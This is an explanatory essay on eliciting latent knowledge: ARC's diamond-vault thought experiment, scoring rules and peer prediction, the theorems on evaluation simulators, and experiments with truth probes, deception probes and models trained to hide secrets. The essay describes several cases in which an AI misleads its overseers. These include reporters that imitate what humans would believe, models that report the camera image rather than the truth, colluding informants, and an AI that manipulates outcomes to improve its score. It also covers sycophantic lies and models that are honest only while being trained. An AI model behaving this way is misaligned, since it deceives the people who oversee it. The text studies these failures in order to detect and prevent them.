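The owner could also ignore the AI's reasons and record how often it is right. The usual tool is a *scoring rule*, which compares a stated probability with what happened. One scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between them. If the AI gives a probability *p* that the diamond is safe, its penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the diamond is safe and *p*² if it is gone.

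If the AI really thinks that the probability is *q*, it expects an average penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, and the squared difference is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the AI does best by stating the probability it believes. Scoring rules with this property are called *proper*, and they work no matter how much more the forecaster knows than the person keeping score.

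But the owner has to enter an outcome, and she can see the vault only through a camera. She asks whether the diamond will be safe and marks the answer by what the camera shows, so the scoring rule rewards an accurate forecast of the camera image. Suppose the AI estimates a 30% probability that a plan will leave the diamond safe and a 95% probability that the camera will show a diamond. If it truthfully reports 30%, its expected penalty is 0.65² + 0.0475, or 0.47. If it reports 95%, its expected penalty is 0.0475, about a tenth as much.

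Occasional inspections can repair this if they are sound. Suppose the owner has a jeweller examine the stone on a random tenth of occasions, and the AI can't tell in advance which. If the owner scores the AI only on those occasions and discards the rest, its best report is 30% every time. If she scores the other nine-tenths by the camera, the best report becomes 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 95%, or 88.5%, which is nearly as misleading as the 95% it would report without inspections.

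Even then, the rule is safe only for a forecaster who can't influence the outcome. The smallest average penalty the AI can achieve is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 when the diamond is equally likely to stay or disappear and zero when its fate is certain. An AI that both runs the vault and is rewarded according to its Brier score could therefore lower its penalty by making sure the diamond disappears and forecasting that it will.

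### Comparing several informants

If the owner can never observe the outcome, she might still question several informants and compare their answers. A simple vote would reward each informant for agreeing with the majority. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) improves on a vote by having each person give an answer and predict how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

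For example, suppose 60% of the informants say that the diamond is safe and 40% say that it is gone, but on average they predicted 75% and 25%. Each answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so "gone" scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47, and "safe" scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.22. The minority answer wins because it was more common than predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so that nobody gains by lying about their predictions.

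This rule rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about the opinions of others. Someone who believes the diamond is gone expects more people to share that view than the group as a whole will predict, so her own opinion is her best guess at a surprisingly common answer. The argument requires many respondents who start from the same probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule. It also shows only that honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

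*Peer prediction* uses the same idea without the extra question. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it to language models. One model, the expert, estimates the probability of a second model's answer before and after reading a third model's answer. The third model's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so its answer scores well if it helps the expert predict the second model's.

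Suppose two AIs have each privately judged whether the diamond is safe or gone. Both judge it safe 63% of the time, both judge it gone 23% of the time, and each of the two possible disagreements happens 7% of the time. The expert knows these figures and expects honest answers, but needs to know nothing about the diamond itself. If the first AI judges the diamond safe and says so, its answer raises the expert's probability that the second will say "safe" from 70% to 90%, and the first AI expects a score of about 0.12. If it says "gone" instead, that probability falls to 23%, and it expects a score of about −0.9.

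Qiu and colleagues restate the classical theorem that honesty is an equilibrium when all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. They call the shared prior unrealistic and prove a weaker result for groups whose priors differ, which is that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the groups are large and varied. Suppose that no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of about 2.7, and that no two priors differ by more than that factor. For a yes-or-no question, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, roughly 1,300 participants and as many experts are enough by their formula, though fewer may also be enough.

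Their experiments used far fewer. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many, and saw no correct answers. On about 37,000 questions, the second training still recovered most of the accuracy lost in the first. It also worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

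Weak judges that directly assessed answers from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain this with an analogy to jurors. A capable juror can work out the answer alone and gains little from a witness, but a weak juror has to rely on testimony, so it matters more whether that testimony is helpful or misleading.

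The results varied with the models and the subject. In one series of tests, an honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy on between 44% and 81% of questions, where chance would give 50%. Across areas of mathematics, average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In most of the tests, the deceptive models had been prompted to lie, though the method also worked on the reading model that Wen and colleagues had trained on approval.

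Collusion is the larger problem, since the theorem covers only one liar at a time. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest models did better against two deceivers, and results were mixed against three. Qiu and colleagues regard guarantees against collusion as an open problem.

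In the vault, AIs that collude can all report what the camera shows. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be safe or gone, and several honest AIs agree with one another 90% of the time. Each then averages a score of about 0.37. Now suppose the camera shows a diamond half the time, and the AIs all report what it shows, whatever they believe. If the expert has learned this habit, their answers predict one another perfectly, and each averages 0.69. They can do this without exchanging messages because they all see the same picture. The owner would do better to choose informants that have different sources of information and no common view of the camera, but then she already has something close to a set of independent sensors.

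## Why is a truthful reporter hard to train?

Outside checks on the AI's answers can't help when the owner's channels would look the same whether or not the diamond is there. ARC hoped to avoid needing such checks by training a reporter to answer honestly. But people supply the training examples, and a reporter can match their answers either by translating what the predictor has worked out or by imitating people.

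### Two answers from the same predictor

Christiano and colleagues test their ideas on an imagined case in which the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net represents each variable as a node, with arrows running from causes to effects. Each node has a table of probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it.

A small net for the vault needs four nodes: the plan, whether someone has hacked the camera, whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and what the video shows. The plan affects the camera and the diamond, which together determine the video. The video shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if the camera has been switched to a stored picture. Otherwise it shows an empty pedestal.

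Suppose the vault could carry out a long list of actions that switches the camera to a stored picture of the diamond and unlocks a back door. The predictor can follow the list, and it assigns a 99% probability to the camera being hacked and, independently, a 5% probability to the diamond staying where it is. The probability that the video shows a diamond is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99, or about 99%, so the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond.

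The human's net has the same four nodes, but she can't understand the list. For a plan like this, she estimates a 1% chance that the camera is hacked and a 90% chance that the diamond stays.

Now somebody asks whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal. The *direct translator* is a reporter that puts the predictor's own conclusions into human terms:

1. It looks up the predictor's probability that the diamond is there, given the forecast video. This is 0.05 ÷ 0.9905, or about 5%.
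2. It matches the predictor's node to the human's node for the diamond. This is trivial here, but it could take a complicated rule if the two nets had different nodes.
3. It answers no.

The *human simulator* is a reporter that says what a human would conclude from the same observations:

1. It takes from the predictor only what a human would see, namely the earlier footage, the list of actions and the forecast video.
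2. It runs the human's net on them. A picture of a diamond leaves two possibilities. Either the diamond is there (0.9), or it is gone and someone has hacked the camera (0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001). The probability that it is there is 0.9 ÷ 0.901, or 99.9%.
3. It answers yes.

If training produces the human simulator, asking it questions doesn't help the owner. It gives a reassuring answer about any plan whose video would fool her, so the search is as likely as before to choose such a plan.

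### What 10,000 labels can teach

Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and get every one right. The translator and the simulator both match every label, because the human's conclusion about each scene is true. They get the same score, so which one training produces depends on the *inductive bias* of the training procedure, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the examples equally well.

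Now suppose thieves fooled the people in 20 of the scenes, so that 20 labels say "safe" although the diamond was gone. The simulator makes the same mistakes and still agrees with all 10,000 labels. The translator says "gone" and loses 20 points for being right. (If the 20 errors were slips of the pen, the simulator couldn't predict them either, and both reporters would lose 20 points.)

A strong enough bias towards the honest reporter could outweigh some wrong labels. If it could outweigh 50, then 20 wrong labels would do no harm, but 60 would. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat bad data as the lesser problem. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, they think training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. If training takes a billion examples, the rate might have to be about one in a billion, which they think may be achievable.

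There are several proposals for removing errors from the labels. People could mark an answer wrong only when they are confident that another answer is better. An AI critic could point out how a label might be mistaken, and people could recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter's behaviour. But even perfect labels would only make the two reporters fit the training data equally well.

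### The two theorems

Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem about each of these situations in June 2026. Their evaluator can be a person or any other mechanism that grades answers, so they use the term *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer it expects the evaluator to accept. An AI is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible average score in each situation.

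An evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, given what the AI observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes such mistakes when labeling training data, every robustly capable AI is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator.

Suppose that when a photo covers the lens, the evaluator accepts "safe" nine times in ten, although the diamond is almost always gone. Saying "safe" then earns 0.9 points on average, and saying "gone" earns 0.1. To get the highest possible score, an AI must say "safe". By the reasoning behind Theorem 4.1, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information believes that the diamond is gone, so it says something it doesn't believe. Unpredictable mistakes needn't have this effect. If the evaluator misjudges a random tenth of all scenes, then when the diamond is gone, saying "gone" still earns 0.9 on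 average and saying "safe" earns 0.1.

The theorem covers only AIs with a perfect training score. A translator that agrees with 9,980 of 10,000 labels doesn't have a perfect score, so the theorem leaves open the possibility that training could produce one, but only if training stops short of a perfect score.

According to Theorem 5.2, this tie means that a training strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI if two assumptions hold. The first is that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. The second is that the training strategy is *indifferent* among robustly capable AIs, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any AI with the highest possible score in training.

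The proof compares two goals: saying what is most likely true and saying what the evaluator believes. During training, the same answers are best for both, so an AI that always tries to agree with the evaluator gets a perfect score. A training strategy that is indifferent between the two goals may produce such an AI. When the evaluator later makes a mistake, this AI repeats it.

The proof relies mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent among equally capable AIs. Developers who can't exclude any top-scoring AI can't exclude a dishonest one. The theorem gives no probability of ending up with a dishonest AI, so it is consistent with a strategy that produces an honest one in 999 runs out of 1,000. The paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is therefore broader than its result. The theorem shows that indifferent training can't guarantee an honest AI, but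 it leaves open a high chance of success, or a method that distinguishes equally capable AIs by something other than their scores. Friedl and colleagues hope that researchers will try feedback based on a model's internal workings.

### A game of proposals and counterexamples

ARC had already found this tie in 2021 and spent much of its report trying to break it. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game in which a *builder* proposes a training strategy and a *breaker* describes a predictor and a human for which the strategy might produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can reply that the description is inconsistent, or that the strategy would produce the honest reporter. If neither reply holds, the builder has to propose another strategy.

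The breaker's case only has to be possible, even if it is unlikely. Under this deliberately strict *worst-case method*, one convincing counterexample defeats a strategy, however well it might work elsewhere. The builder can try to find labels that the simulator would get wrong, or add a term that penalizes the simulator more than the translator.

### Better labels

One way to get labels that the simulator would get wrong is to have a trusted operator try tricks on the vault and record what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a human could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is sound. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the scene wrong, while the translator gets it right.

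But the observer would have understood the trick if someone had explained it to her. A reporter could therefore imitate an ideal observer, who has only human knowledge but checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would agree with the operator's labels wherever the predictor had detected the trick, but it would still miss a trick outside human knowledge. In ARC's example, the vault corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands.

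So the builder next proposes extending human knowledge with AI assistants. This faces ARC's objection to debate and amplification, that explaining what a model has learned may take far more resources than training it. A reporter could imitate the best-informed human that the available resources allow, agree with all her labels, and still miss whatever she had not learned.

*Imitative generalization* tries to avoid waiting for science to improve the human's model of the world. It searches for the change to her model that would let her make the best predictions. She then adopts the new model, uses it to operate the vault and labels the results. If the search works as well as ordinary training does, her model should be about as good as the predictor's.

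This could go wrong if the best model did not include concepts like diamonds or robbers. The human would predict the video very well but could not say what the prediction meant for her diamond. This is ontology mismatch again, now within the thinking of the person who is supposed to supply the labels.

Christiano and colleagues don't consider this hopeless, since people may still learn to read the finished model. They compare that task to aliens giving us the code of a simulation we live in and a program that displays the result as video. We might need tens of thousands of years to discover such code but only a few years to find ourselves in it. But ARC wanted to describe how people would recognise the right match, and a search for one could again end with a human simulator.

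### Penalties on bad reporters

If both reporters match every label, training could still favour one for some other feature, most simply its length. The simulator must contain a model of how humans reason, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary for human concepts. Suppose the human model takes a million symbols and the dictionary needs 1,000 symbols for each of 500 concepts. The translator is then half as long as the simulator, and a penalty on complexity would favour it. But if each concept took 3,000 symbols, the translator would be 50% longer than the simulator. The translator's length can grow with the predictor, with no obvious limit, while the simulator's depends only on the human.

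ARC worked through a version of this in the Game of Life, a simulated world in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and three rules determine the next step. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as a group of five cells that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, but the simulator only has to store how the objects behave. The pattern is short for an object of five cells but could be enormous for one of a billion, while the rule "moves diagonally" would be hardly any longer for the larger object.

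A penalty on computing time may not reliably favor the translator either. It could help because the predictor has already done its reasoning, so the translator may only have to look up the result, while the simulator has to work through the human's model. But a predictor's net might have 10 trillion nodes, and an answer might depend on a great many of them. The simulator's work wouldn't grow to match if the training scenes were fairly easy for a human to reason about. Adding very hard problems, such as reading an encrypted message, wouldn't necessarily separate the two, because the predictor may not be able to solve them either. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the one about length, because they can't rule out a set of training scenes that would give the translator a lasting advantage in speed.

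The order in which the predictor computes things might also reveal the simulator. The predictor computes the forecast video last. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, but the simulator must wait for the video, because a late clue, such as a ripped screen, might show the human what happened. Training could therefore penalise reporters that rely on late results.

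To defeat this penalty, the breaker imagines a very careful robber. He first makes the camera show a diamond permanently, and he will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is hacked, the human is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the computation has not yet determined whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes that either the diamond is safe or the human will think so. It finishes before the translator can, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

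ARC's next idea is to penalize a reporter that would work with many different predictors. The translator might find the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would produce nonsense with almost any other predictor. The simulator needs only the nodes that represent the video, so it would work with many predictors and be penalized. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsensical answers if it isn't. To do this, it would have to store a description of that predictor, which may be short even if the predictor is huge. For example, a predictor based on low-level physics could track a vast number of atoms that all follow the same few laws.

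Finally, people could compare a reporter's answers across scenes. Suppose two scenes have almost the same actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably a simulator. To avoid detection, a simulator would have to keep its answers consistent across countless scenes, which might be harder than answering honestly.

The breaker replies that a reporter could learn which answers look consistent to a human checker. The difficulty of learning this depends mainly on the human's model, so it might still be easier than translation if the predictor is complicated enough. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". They think some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage, and were fairly optimistic overall. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about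 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to play the builder by submitting proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal earned a prize if the judges thought it overcame all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, even if it didn't solve the problem. ARC published a new counterexample to each of the main winning ideas.

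One winner, Sam Marks, proposed that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. Suppose a robber takes the diamond after putting up a screen that shows a picture of it. The screen takes one second to go up on his first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the video. The translator's answer is "gone" every time. The simulator's answer is "gone" nine times and then switches to "safe", although the tenth robbery is almost the same as the ninth. Training could penalise such jumps.

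Applying this penalty requires measuring how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is the change in the predictor's internal state. But the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" changes the text slightly and the meaning greatly. The translator's answers would then have to change abruptly whenever the meaning did, and the simulator's might look smoother. ARC considered requiring a more continuous internal state but found no version that reliably favoured the translator. Even in ordinary physics, a small change in a ball's speed can greatly change where it is a few seconds later.

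Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel proposed versions of another winning idea, which was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, and adapt the reporter at each step. For the weakest predictor, translation may well be the simplest way to answer. After that, training would penalise only the size of each change. If adjusting the translator adds 10 units of complexity and replacing it with a simulator adds 1,000, the reporter should remain a translator throughout. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later adjustment is small.

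The plan fails if a predictor starts to use a completely different way of modelling the world. The new method might at first have a weight of only 1% in its forecasts, so the predictor's behaviour would hardly change, but the translator would immediately need a whole second dictionary. If that dictionary took 1,500 units and a simulator still took 1,000, training would add the simulator. The reporter would then translate what the predictor models in the old way and imitate humans about the rest. After years of honest answers, its owner would get no warning of the change.

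### What ARC works on now

ARC has since moved away from its 2021 proposals, according to 4o4 AI's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a third-party summary. ARC seems to have kept its larger aim, since a copy of its homepage on Longterm Wiki still refers readers to the 2021 report for the broader agenda.

The new approach is to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, and to judge an explanation by how well it predicts that behaviour. The usual way to predict a network's behaviour is to run it on random inputs and count the results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the goal of doing better than this. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, describes the conjecture behind that goal, the *matching sampling principle*, as the claim that a method based on the network's internal structure can estimate whatever random sampling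 can, at least as well.

A reporter that lies only in rare circumstances could pass every test that people thought to run, but an explanation of how it produces its answers might reveal the exception. Coin tosses illustrate the difference. The chance that 40 fair coins all land heads is about one in a trillion, so someone who tossed 40 coins a million times would almost certainly never see it happen. Someone who understood how the coins behave could calculate the chance without tossing them.

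The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has so far worked on much simpler cases, including small networks whose internal numbers are random. In 2026, it started a public contest to improve its estimates for such networks. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* credits the matching sampling principle with turning the agenda into concrete technical problems.

Christiano returned to lead the organisation in 2026. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes a use for the new methods that is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge, though it doesn't mention that problem by name. If people understood why a model's predictions were accurate in training, they could foresee when they would stop being accurate, for instance because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained.

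Christiano thinks the plan depends on two assumptions. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second, which he considers less than 50% likely, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. This second assumption is nearly the opposite of the one that ruled out AI-assisted science in 2021. ARC now hopes that an automatic search can find the explanations too. Christiano puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

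### How much a worst case proves

A sceptic could accept every counterexample and still expect ordinary training to produce an honest reporter. The counterexamples describe predictors that might exist, but they don't show that real training leads to such predictors, or that it would choose the simulator if it did. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that some people hold this view. They also say that training on easy questions could plausibly be enough, since translating the information already in the predictor may be the most natural way to answer.

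Christiano and colleagues give several reasons for studying the worst case anyway. A method that works for human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and little time to find another. Researchers can also test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to try one in an experiment, and a list of possible failures helps experimenters know what to look for. Christiano's group also thinks it would be strange if a method could handle the messy reasoning of a real AI but not the tidy reasoning of an artificial Bayes net.

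These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't show that training is likely to produce the simulator. Several of the counterexamples assume that the translator is longer or slower than a complete imitation of human reasoning, and whether that is true of real networks is an empirical question.

Christiano and colleagues describe a more ordinary reason to worry in an appendix. Their main examples assume that the reporter has to build its model of humans from scratch, but a real predictor may already contain one, because it has to forecast what people will do and say. A reporter that shares the predictor's computation could imitate humans with very little extra work by reusing that model. This seems especially relevant to language models, which learn to predict text that people wrote. ARC set the case aside because stopping the reporter from reusing the predictor's model wouldn't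 stop it from building its own.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That estimate covers much more than reporters, but it suggests that even the leading advocate of the worst-case method doesn't expect the worst case to be typical.

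## What have experiments with language models found?

ARC's counterexamples describe networks that might exist. To learn what real networks do, researchers have mostly studied language models, whose computations they can record in full. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or piece of a word. If the model contains information that it leaves out of its output, that information should be detectable in the activations.

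Researchers usually look for it with a probe. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A high total counts as "true". The probe's AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher total than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

### Searching for truth without labels

A reporter that learns from human labels can match them by imitating people, so one early idea was to use no labels at all. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method shows the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". A probe turns the two sets of activations into probabilities *p* and *n*, and training looks for weights that keep this penalty low:

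(*p* + *n* − 1)² + min(*p*, *n*)²

The first term is zero only if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The total penalty is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.13 for 0.9 and 0.8.

Things other than truth also keep the penalty low. A typical person's opinion assigns opposite values to "yes" and "no" too, so a human simulator would pass. The penalty also stays the same if *p* and *n* change places. The search therefore doesn't establish which end of its scale means "true", and someone has to decide that using labelled examples. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports Fabien Roger's 2023 finding that this step alone gave some probes with random weights a high AUROC. Reversing the answers of a random probe with an AUROC of 0.2, for example,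 raises its AUROC to 0.8.

### A vault written in code

ARC's first proposal was to train the reporter on scenes that people understand and hope that it stays honest on the rest. Roger and colleagues tested whether honesty carries over in this way, using their vault of short programs and its three checks.

They wrote 105 templates for the actions of the protector and the robber. The 29 easy ones never make all the checks pass when the diamond is gone, but the 76 hard ones can. From these they generated two sets of programs for training:

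- *Trusted*: 5,000 programs with easy actions only, so the checks always match the truth. The diamond is safe in half of them.
- *Untrusted*: 20,000 programs with easy and hard actions. In 40% the diamond is safe and every check passes. In 10% it is gone and every check still passes. In 35% every check fails, and in the remaining 15% the checks disagree.

A small code model with 350 million parameters, the equivalent of ARC's predictor, learned to predict each check from the text of the program, with an AUROC of 0.97. The task was then to tell real passes from fake ones. The researchers could get the right answer for every program by looking for the diamond in the vault after the program ran, but they withheld the untrusted answers from the methods under test.

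The simplest baseline trains the model only on the trusted programs. In those programs, the checks pass exactly when the diamond is present, so the model may learn to predict either one. A second baseline trains on the check results from all the programs, so every fake pass gets a wrong label.

A better method used the 3,000 programs in which the checks disagree. Disagreement shows something has interfered with at least one check. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these programs from the trusted ones, then applied it to programs where every check passed. They hoped a successful trick would look much like a failed one inside the predictor.

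On the vault programs, four methods beat both baselines. The upper bound was the performance of a probe trained on the true answers. The paper is inconsistent about how close the four methods came to it: according to the text, none came close, but the summary table reports that they did.

The other three datasets gave weaker results:

- *Stories* about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and sometimes forges the evidence instead. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the true outcome. The tampering probe did best but remained far below the ceiling.
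- *Texts* that a model rewrites according to a list of conditions. GPT-4 decided whether the last condition really applied. The tampering probe again beat the baselines and fell short of the ceiling.
- *Functions* that pass the tests shown with them but may be wrong. Reference solutions settled most of the answers. The simple baselines did better than the new methods.

Roger and colleagues call the vault their least realistic dataset and the functions the closest to a problem engineers will soon face, so the methods did worst on the dataset where success would have mattered most. The methods may not be the cause, however, because the model predicted the function tests poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77, and may not have learned to distinguish correct functions from wrong ones.

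### Wrong answers for Bob

Mallen and colleagues wanted to be certain that their models had learned the right answers. They took eight language models and trained a separate copy of each on each of 12 subjects, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the model had to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. For 23 + 45, it would accept 68 for Alice and 78 for Bob. The true labels came from arithmetic or from the datasets used to build the questions.

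The hardest test resembled the owner's position. A probe trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions was tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On average, a probe that had learned Bob's mistakes had an AUROC of 0.53 on those questions (the floor), and a probe trained and tested with the true answers in Alice's contexts reached 0.87 (the ceiling). The best method recovered 75% of that gap, for an AUROC just under 0.8. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

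This is encouraging because Alice's questions have the same ambiguity as ARC's easy scenes. In her contexts, the correct answer matches the answer the model is about to give, so training could have produced a probe for either. The probes mostly tracked the correct answer in the middle layers but became less predictable in layers nearer the output.

Contrast-consistent search did worse, recovering 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions without labels, which is how its inventors intended it to be used. One likely reason is that Bob's mistaken answers are as consistent as the true ones, so a search for consistency can't distinguish them.

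The researchers also tried to flag suspicious answers without using any examples of them. They recorded the outputs of the probes in every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from the normal pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. The method doesn't reveal the right answer, but the vault's owner might only need to know that an answer is suspicious.

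These models had an advantage that the vault's predictor may lack. Half of their training rewarded correct answers to the same kinds of question, and only a name in the prompt distinguished that half from the other. A model that had never been rewarded for stating the truth might not represent it in such a readable form.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

More recent probes are designed to detect deception itself. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) measured near-perfect AUROCs of at least 0.998 on familiar text across four sizes of model, but the same probes failed when the style of the text changed. After training on varied styles, they recovered to about 0.98, even on styles they had not seen. The paper also tested the popular idea that a model represents deception along a single direction in its activations. One direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80,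 and probes that worked in one subject area did not work in another.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more mixed results in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes for five kinds of truth worked well on one another's examples, but they missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and a second type of lie that the paper calls "expectation-inverted". A probe trained on this second type had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which means that, given one true and one false statement, it ranked the false one as more truthful about 72% of the time.

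Of these kinds of falsehood, sycophancy is the closest to the vault case, because a human simulator also gives people the answer they would reach themselves. Probes transferred to sycophantic lies substantially better in base models, which have learned only to continue text, than in the chat versions of the same models. The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to make the model represent sycophantic lies differently from other falsehoods, so that a general truth probe no longer detects them.

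Some probes may also detect the wrong thing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes on models that were playing characters with counterfactual views, and found that the probes differed mainly in their training data. Some "deception" probes had in effect learned to detect false statements. Such a probe would raise false alarms about plays and stories, since an actor who recites a false line isn't deceiving anybody. It could also miss a misleading answer in which every sentence is true.

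### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it:

- *Taboo*: the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it.
- *User gender*: the model gives advice that fits a woman, or a man, and denies knowing the user's gender.
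- *Hidden instruction*: the prompt contains an instruction in a simple code. The model follows it but won't reveal it.

The researchers know the true answers because they planted the secrets themselves. A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess each secret. In the baseline runs, it received only a question and the reply from the model with the secret. In other runs, it also received the results of a technique for uncovering the secret.

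The most effective techniques used only text. In one, the researchers wrote the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and hidden-instruction models. Almost nothing worked on the taboo models when the questions asked for the secret directly, though asking for the word in another language helped.

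Reading the activations helped less. One tool, the logit lens, converts the activations of a middle layer into the words that the model would write if it stopped there. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can often name. Both generally improved on the baseline. As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original model, which had no secret, and there they usually gave the auditor no help. But these tools can find only what a model is computing at the time, and a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret.

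The first version of this experiment made the tools look better than they were, because the researchers had trained the taboo and gender models on little besides their secrets, which left unusually clear traces in the models' activations. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the tools became much less successful with the taboo models. Secrets that emerge over long and varied training may be even harder to find.

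### A model that answers questions about activations

A probe answers one question, whereas ARC's reporter should answer any question a person puts to it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something closer to that:

1. They run the model under study on a prompt and save its activations from a middle layer.
2. They insert these into a second model, the oracle, at places in its prompt that hold only a placeholder. The oracle starts out as a copy of the same model.
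3. They ask the oracle a question in ordinary English, such as whether a statement is true or what word the first model is hiding.

The oracle learns to do this from about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions that the first model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle predicts the words before or after the place where the activations came from. These last examples need no human labels, because the text contains the answer.

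Karvonen and colleagues tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models without further training. For the hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For 20 taboo models, it scored 21%, compared with 4%. In another test, they trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and then gave them only a name. The oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from the activations of three open models, and 35% from those of Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of an open model scored about 5%.

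The oracles often guess wrong, and their answers don't show when they are guessing, because they weren't trained to express doubt. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept answers to only 19.4% of the questions, but 94.3% of those answers were right.

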